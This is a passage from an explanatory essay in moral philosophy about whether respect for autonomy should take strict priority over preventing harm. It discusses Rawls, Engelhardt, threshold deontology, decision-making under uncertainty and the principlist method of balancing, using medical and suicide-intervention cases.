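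Rawls admitted that lexical orders seem to "offend our sense of moderation and good judgment". He thought they work only if the first principle has a limited scope and people can fully satisfy it. He ranked equal basic liberties first because a society can secure them and then turn to economic inequality. If he had ranked maximizing happiness first, his second principle would never have applied, because a society can always produce more happiness.

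The difference between respecting autonomy and promoting it also matters here. A person can fully satisfy a duty not to overrule others by leaving them alone, and can then consider their welfare. But nobody can finish promoting autonomy, since someone's ability to run their own life could always be greater. A person who gave this aim lexical priority would therefore never get to consider welfare. Even for liberty, Rawls claimed only that a lexical order might be a useful approximation in special conditions, and he was discussing the institutions of a whole society, not what a ranger should do.

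### Engelhardt's principle of permission

The American philosopher and doctor H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr. based his medical ethics on consent. His book *The Foundations of Bioethics* (1986) is about how "moral strangers" can deal with each other. *Moral vulnerability among moral strangers* (2024) describes them as people who share no morality and recognise no common moral authority. A Catholic nurse and an atheist patient may be moral strangers and still have to agree on the patient's care.

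Engelhardt had already set out much of the argument with the lawyer Michele Malloy in *Suicide and Assisting Suicide* (1982). They argue that nobody can judge what is best for another person without ranking benefits and harms, and people disagree about the ranking, for example about how much suffering a given chance of a cure is worth. Asking what an impartial observer would choose does not settle the disagreement, because one would first have to decide what moral sense to give the observer, which is the thing in dispute. Engelhardt and Malloy conclude that people who want to settle such disagreements peacefully share only a commitment to respect each other's freedom, which is enough to condemn force against innocent people who have not consented to it.

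In the book's second edition (1996), Engelhardt renamed autonomy the principle of permission. *Critical Overview of Principlist Theories* (Mallia, 2013) explains that he put it first because he thought permission was the only authority left once people could not agree about value, not because he thought freedom was the most valuable thing. What counts as doing good to someone then depends on what the people involved have agreed. This makes the priority of permission very strict. On his view, a doctor cannot argue that a patient's good outweighs the lack of permission, because the doctor has no authority to say what that good is.

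For suicide, Engelhardt and Malloy accept only soft paternalism, which they call weak paternalism. They would let others hold a suicidal person for a short assessment if there are reasonable grounds to doubt that the person is competent. They think the ordinary rules for committing people to hospital are enough, and cite California's limit of 72 hours, which the state could extend by fourteen days if the person was in imminent danger. Dworkin suggests that citizens have in effect taken out insurance against their own mistakes, but Engelhardt and Malloy reply that a competent person can decline the insurance.

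Engelhardt and Malloy justify the short hold by implied consent, arguing that a reasonable person would not mind a check. This is a weak point, because the person being held may be saying clearly that they do mind. Engelhardt and Malloy can reply that nobody yet knows whether this person is competent to refuse. That reply is sensible, but it justifies the hold by uncertainty about competence instead of by permission.

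The principle also has critics. James Lindemann Nelson asked why anyone should keep an agreement that has stopped serving their interests. If the answer is that agreements keep the peace, then peace is more basic than permission, but Engelhardt denied that his ethics rested on a concern for peace. *Moral vulnerability among moral strangers* objects that where inequality is severe, an ethics based only on permission leaves people open to exploitation. A woman about to lose her flat may give permission for nearly anything, and the principle gives nobody a duty to help her with the rent. Engelhardt regretted how little his principle contained.

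### Five reasons for interfering

A great deal of interference is compatible with putting autonomy first. What matters is the reason for it, not how dangerous the choice is.

| Reason for interfering | Example | Does it override an autonomous choice? | Does the ranking survive? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice was not autonomous | The man who does not know that the bridge is unsafe | No | Yes | An observer may be mistaken, or may call a choice impaired only because it is bad |
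| Interfering protects later autonomy | Suzie, who would recover from her grief | Yes, if her present choice is autonomous | Only if putting autonomy first means promoting it | It could justify months of confinement |
| The person agreed beforehand | Marta's self-binding directive | Not if she has lost capacity | Yes, while only the earlier choice is autonomous | If both choices are autonomous, the ranking favours neither |
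| Others would be harmed | A man with a dangerous infection who refuses to stay at home | Yes | Yes, if it covers only choices that mainly affect the chooser | Grief and expense are harms too, and most choices cause some |
| The harm to the person is too great | Tom, who knows that he would get over his disappointment | Yes | Not as a strict ranking | Someone has to say how great is too great |

The first reason is the easiest to reconcile with the ranking, but it depends heavily on what counts as "autonomous". Mallia reports a complaint by K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, two critics of the four principles, that when a refusal seems irrational, one doctor may conclude that it is not autonomous and overrule it, while another may accept it because the patient is competent. Both can claim to be respecting autonomy, so ranking autonomy first does not settle their disagreement.

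Overriding a choice to protect later autonomy still ranks autonomy first, but it trades one choice for others. Rawls's priority rule, which Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2024* (2024) reproduces, allows a similar trade, since it lets a society restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty. But the rule compares systems of liberties that all citizens share. Applying it to Suzie requires treating her life as such a system, in which more freedom next year justifies less this month, and she may not accept that trade.

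Consistency is also a problem. The brother who could overrule one of his sister's choices to stop their aunt from overruling two of them faced what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls the paradox of deontology. A common answer is that each person must avoid committing a violation now, but need not keep the total number of violations low. Someone who relies on this answer cannot easily justify overruling Suzie once so that she will have more choices later.

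Harm to others is less of an exception than it seems, because Feinberg and Engelhardt limit the priority of autonomy to what people do with their own lives, just as a country's right to govern itself doesn't include a right to attack its neighbours. The man with the infection threatens other people's bodies, so they can accept that the authorities may isolate him. It is harder to say what they should think if his refusal would infect nobody but would cost the city a lot of money.

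Robert Veatch, an American medical ethicist, ranked autonomy and justice above the two principles concerned with good and bad results, and allowed principles to be balanced only within each pair. But he had "no doubt" that some consequences for society deserve to override autonomy. Mallia thinks this contradicts the ranking. Veatch hoped to separate consequences that raise a question of justice from total benefits, which he thought could never override autonomy by themselves. If that distinction works, he can keep the ranking, but he left the task of drawing it for the future.

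### An exception for very great harm

Only the fifth reason is incompatible with giving autonomy strict priority. Someone who wants to stop Tom purely for his own good, after a careful inquiry, must accept that autonomy comes first only up to a point.

Philosophers call this kind of view threshold deontology. A deontologist thinks some acts are wrong even when they would have better results. A threshold deontologist allows exceptions when the results of obeying the rule would be bad enough, whereas an absolutist never does. The threshold may be fixed, or it may rise with the seriousness of the wrong. A rising threshold suits interference with autonomy better, since it could let the ranger hold the hiker's sleeve to prevent a broken leg but require a much greater harm to justify a month in a locked ward.

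Larry Alexander objects that any such threshold is arbitrary. If someone may torture an innocent person to save a thousand lives, why not to save nine hundred? *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) summarizes the worry that thresholds are "alien additions", which deontologists adopt only to escape counterexamples. Similarly, if losing forty good years is enough to justify overruling Tom, one can ask why losing thirty-nine is not.

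Thresholds also seem to reward people for making things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Alexander's example of a disaster that threatens one person too few to reach the threshold for killing an innocent person to save the rest. It might then be permissible to pull one more person into danger, because the killing would now be allowed and would save everyone else. Similarly, if doctors may overrule a patient only when death is close, waiting until she is sicker could make a forbidden treatment permissible. Nobody intended this for Patricia, but a judge refused to approve force in 2023, and another judge lifted the ban on it in 2025 partly because she was nearer to death.

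Defenders can reply that the threshold is vague, like the word "bald", and may exist even if nobody can state it exactly. That reply doesn't explain why the threshold lies roughly where it does. For that, they can consult people's considered judgements about many cases, as philosophers do for most moral questions. But the results will be rough, and as Gillon noted, cultures differ in how much weight they give to autonomy.

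A better reply is that the threshold comes from weighing two reasons the view already recognizes, so it isn't an addition. Tom's good gives others a reason to stop him even when the harm is small, but his right to decide for himself is usually a much stronger reason against it. The threshold is the point at which the first reason becomes as strong as the second. This removes most of the mystery about the threshold, and beyond it we still weigh the same two reasons.

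The drawback is that respect for autonomy then loses its lexical priority and becomes a very weighty pro tanto duty. Work by Amartya Sen suggests that a sliding threshold may give the same verdicts as a kind of consequentialism in which people give extra weight to the wrongs they would do themselves. The two views could still differ about what Tom may say afterwards. A deontologist can hold that the people who stopped him owe him an apology or an explanation for what they did to him, while a consequentialist may think that they only had to bring about the best result.

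### When nobody knows whether the choice is autonomous

The table assumes that people know whether a choice is autonomous. The stranger who finds someone in a suicidal crisis does not know, and has to weigh the same two risks as staff whose patient refuses treatment. Let p be the chance that the choice is autonomous, W the wrong of overriding an autonomous choice, and L the loss if others leave a non-autonomous choice to run its course. The earlier formula then favours intervention when

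p × W < (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p < L ÷ (W + L).

If W equals L, the stranger should step in when p is below 0.5. If W is nine times L, p has to be below 0.1.

Two people can both say that they put autonomy first and still disagree about how large W is relative to L. Suppose the stranger thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the choice is autonomous. Someone for whom W is nine times L would intervene, but someone for whom it is ninety-nine times L would intervene only if p were below 0.01. The weights also depend on what the stranger would do. Holding a person for a few minutes is a much smaller wrong than confining them for a month, so W may be far smaller than L for the brief hold but not for the confinement.

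Strict priority makes W larger than any possible L, which pushes the threshold down to zero. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that people who hold such a view have three ways to deal with uncertainty, all of them bad. One is to forbid any act with the slightest chance of violating the higher principle. Then nobody could take the drunk man's phone, because there is a slight chance that he decided to resign when he was sober. Another is to apply the priority only when people are certain, which they hardly ever are, so it would make almost no difference to what anyone did.

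The remaining option is to set a level of risk and let people consider the loss only when the risk is below it. Suppose a crisis team may hold someone for an assessment if the chance that the person's choice is autonomous is below 10 percent. In one month, the team holds twenty people, each with a 9 percent chance of having chosen autonomously. If the cases are independent, the chance that the team overrode at least one autonomous choice is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 percent. The rule therefore seems to permit each hold but forbid all twenty together. Someone who weighs W against L avoids this problem, because twenty cases multiply both sides by twenty.

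Failing to stop someone can also be a failure of autonomy, since a person whose illness leads them to destroy everything they have planned for years does not govern their own life either. In such a case, intervening and not intervening both risk the worst kind of failure, and giving that failure infinite weight makes them equally bad. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates the problem with a doctor choosing between three drugs. Each would cure a fatal disease, but the chance of the drug killing the patient is 20 percent for the first, 1 percent for the second and one in a hundred million for the third. If death is infinitely bad, the expected result of each drug is infinitely bad, although the doctor should obviously choose the third.

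Smith's repair keeps the values on separate scales and uses ordinary numbers on each. The doctor first compares the drugs by the risk of death, and considers anything else only if those risks are equal. Similarly, the stranger first compares the two failures of autonomy. If they are equally grave, the stranger should intervene whenever p is below 0.5, so a view that ranks autonomy strictly first can recommend holding the person back. But someone still has to judge how grave each failure is, and ranking autonomy above welfare does not help with that. This approach may also give no reason to help the nihilist in Cholbi's limiting case, who has no aims left that a bad choice could defeat.

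Smith also suggests that people may ignore some risks altogether, depending on how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. This would help the friend who takes the drunk man's phone, because it would be strange if the man had carefully planned the email. It helps the stranger much less. Some people in a suicidal crisis are thinking clearly and many are not, so neither possibility is abnormal enough to ignore.

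### Two principles that always give an answer

A sufficiently strict libertarian and a utilitarian can each find an answer in every case where autonomy conflicts with preventing harm. The claim, sometimes made, that no single principle can resolve this conflict is therefore false if taken literally.

The libertarian forbids force against any adult who has not used it against others, so he would not interfere with the hiker, the father who refuses blood, or Tom. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, he also denies that people have a right to be helped, because failing to help someone is not using them. To settle the stranger's case too, he has to treat a person's protests as decisive, whatever state the person is in. If he makes an exception for people who are confused, he has to say how likely the confusion must be, and his principle doesn't set that threshold.

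He must therefore deny that the size of a loss ever affects whether force is permissible, or that a delirious man's need for protection can justify holding him against his protests. He can still call it callous to walk away from someone in that state, and he may plead with the person for as long as they will listen. But if the person would not listen, he has to say the stranger was wrong to hold on.

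The utilitarian chooses whatever can be expected to produce the most well-being. She would stop Tom if that would make things better overall, and whether his choice is autonomous matters to her only as evidence about the results. She must deny that overruling a clear-headed person is wrong in itself. If the results are good enough, she thinks Tom can complain only about his distress, which she has already counted among the results.

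She can make this easier to accept by telling doctors simply to respect informed refusals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who constantly aim at the best results may fail to achieve them for that reason. But this rule, like the consequentialist's rule against taking blood without consent, protects a patient only as long as its results are good.

She may also have more than one value without noticing, because "well-being" may cover several things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. If she adds running one's own life to the list, she can count Tom's loss when someone overrules him. But she then has to weigh that loss against the other items, so she still faces the conflict between autonomy and preventing harm within what she treats as a single value.

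Pluralists can therefore defend the more modest claim that any principle simple enough to settle every case conflicts with something most people still believe after careful thought. This is a good reason to look for another view, but not a proof, because libertarians and utilitarians can reply that most people are wrong.

### Deciding without a ranking

Pluralists keep all these beliefs, so they need to explain how to choose between them. Edmund Pellegrino, a doctor and philosopher whose criticism Mallia reports, thought that prima facie principles could not be used to resolve conflicts among themselves. If the circumstances of a case determine which principle prevails, one can ask which principle makes those circumstances decisive. Veatch suspected that people who balance principles merely follow their existing prejudices. For example, a doctor who dreads death will tend to judge that preserving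 life matters more.

One response is specification, making principles more precise until they no longer conflict in the case. Beauchamp and Childress adopted this method from the philosophers Henry Richardson and David DeGrazia. In a lecture published by Aarhus University, Beauchamp said that hospitals may have quite different rules about informed consent, but that these are moral rules only if they derive from respect for autonomy and do not violate it.

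A pluralist might start with the rule that nobody may use force on an adult whose choice is informed and voluntary, and add an exception for irreversible harm. The exception permits stopping Tom, but it also permits forcing a transfusion on the father. If she thinks that would be wrong, she could apply the exception only to wishes the person has not held for long. This would protect the father's refusal and still permit stopping Tom, but it would also permit forcing a transfusion on someone who joined the Jehovah's Witnesses last week, and she has to decide whether she can accept that.

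Critics say that people write such exceptions after they have made up their minds. The example suggests this is harder than it sounds, because an exception that gives the desired answer in one case often gives an unwelcome one in another. The process also changed the pluralist's reason from the size of the harm to whether the wish was settled, which is much closer to soft paternalism. Still, two careful people could start from the same principles and arrive at different rules, and Childress doubted that specification could ever remove all conflict.

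What remains calls for balancing, and Beauchamp and Childress set conditions on it. Someone who infringes one principle for the sake of another must, roughly, show that:

- there are better reasons for following the principle that prevails;
- the infringement has a realistic chance of achieving its aim;
- no morally better alternative is available;
- the infringement is as small as the aim allows;
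- they have kept its bad effects to a minimum;
- they have treated everyone affected impartially.

These conditions can settle many cases without anyone deciding whether life is worth more than autonomy. Force-feeding FF was futile as a treatment for her anorexia, so it failed the second condition. Confining a patient who would have accepted a daily phone call fails the third if the calls would have worked as well. The police's handcuffing of a student who had only told her parents she was suicidal probably failed the fourth.

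Tom's case is harder because an intervention could satisfy nearly all of the conditions. A friend might stop him gently and briefly, after every attempt at persuasion had failed, and with good reason to expect that he would recover. Only the first condition would remain in question. It requires that Tom's good be a better reason than his choice, and Feinberg and Arneson disagreed about whether it is.

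Rawls accepted that a pluralist's judgements could be consistent enough for others to predict, even if no principle explained them. He saw nothing irrational in this and allowed that pluralism might be true. He thought critics could refute it only by producing such a principle. Without one, a pluralist who overrules someone can still say which facts would have changed her decision, as the judge did in E's case, and can apply the same standard to the next person. If Tom still asks why his good counted for more than his choice, she can describe how she weighed them, but she cannot prove that someone who weighed them differently made a mistake.
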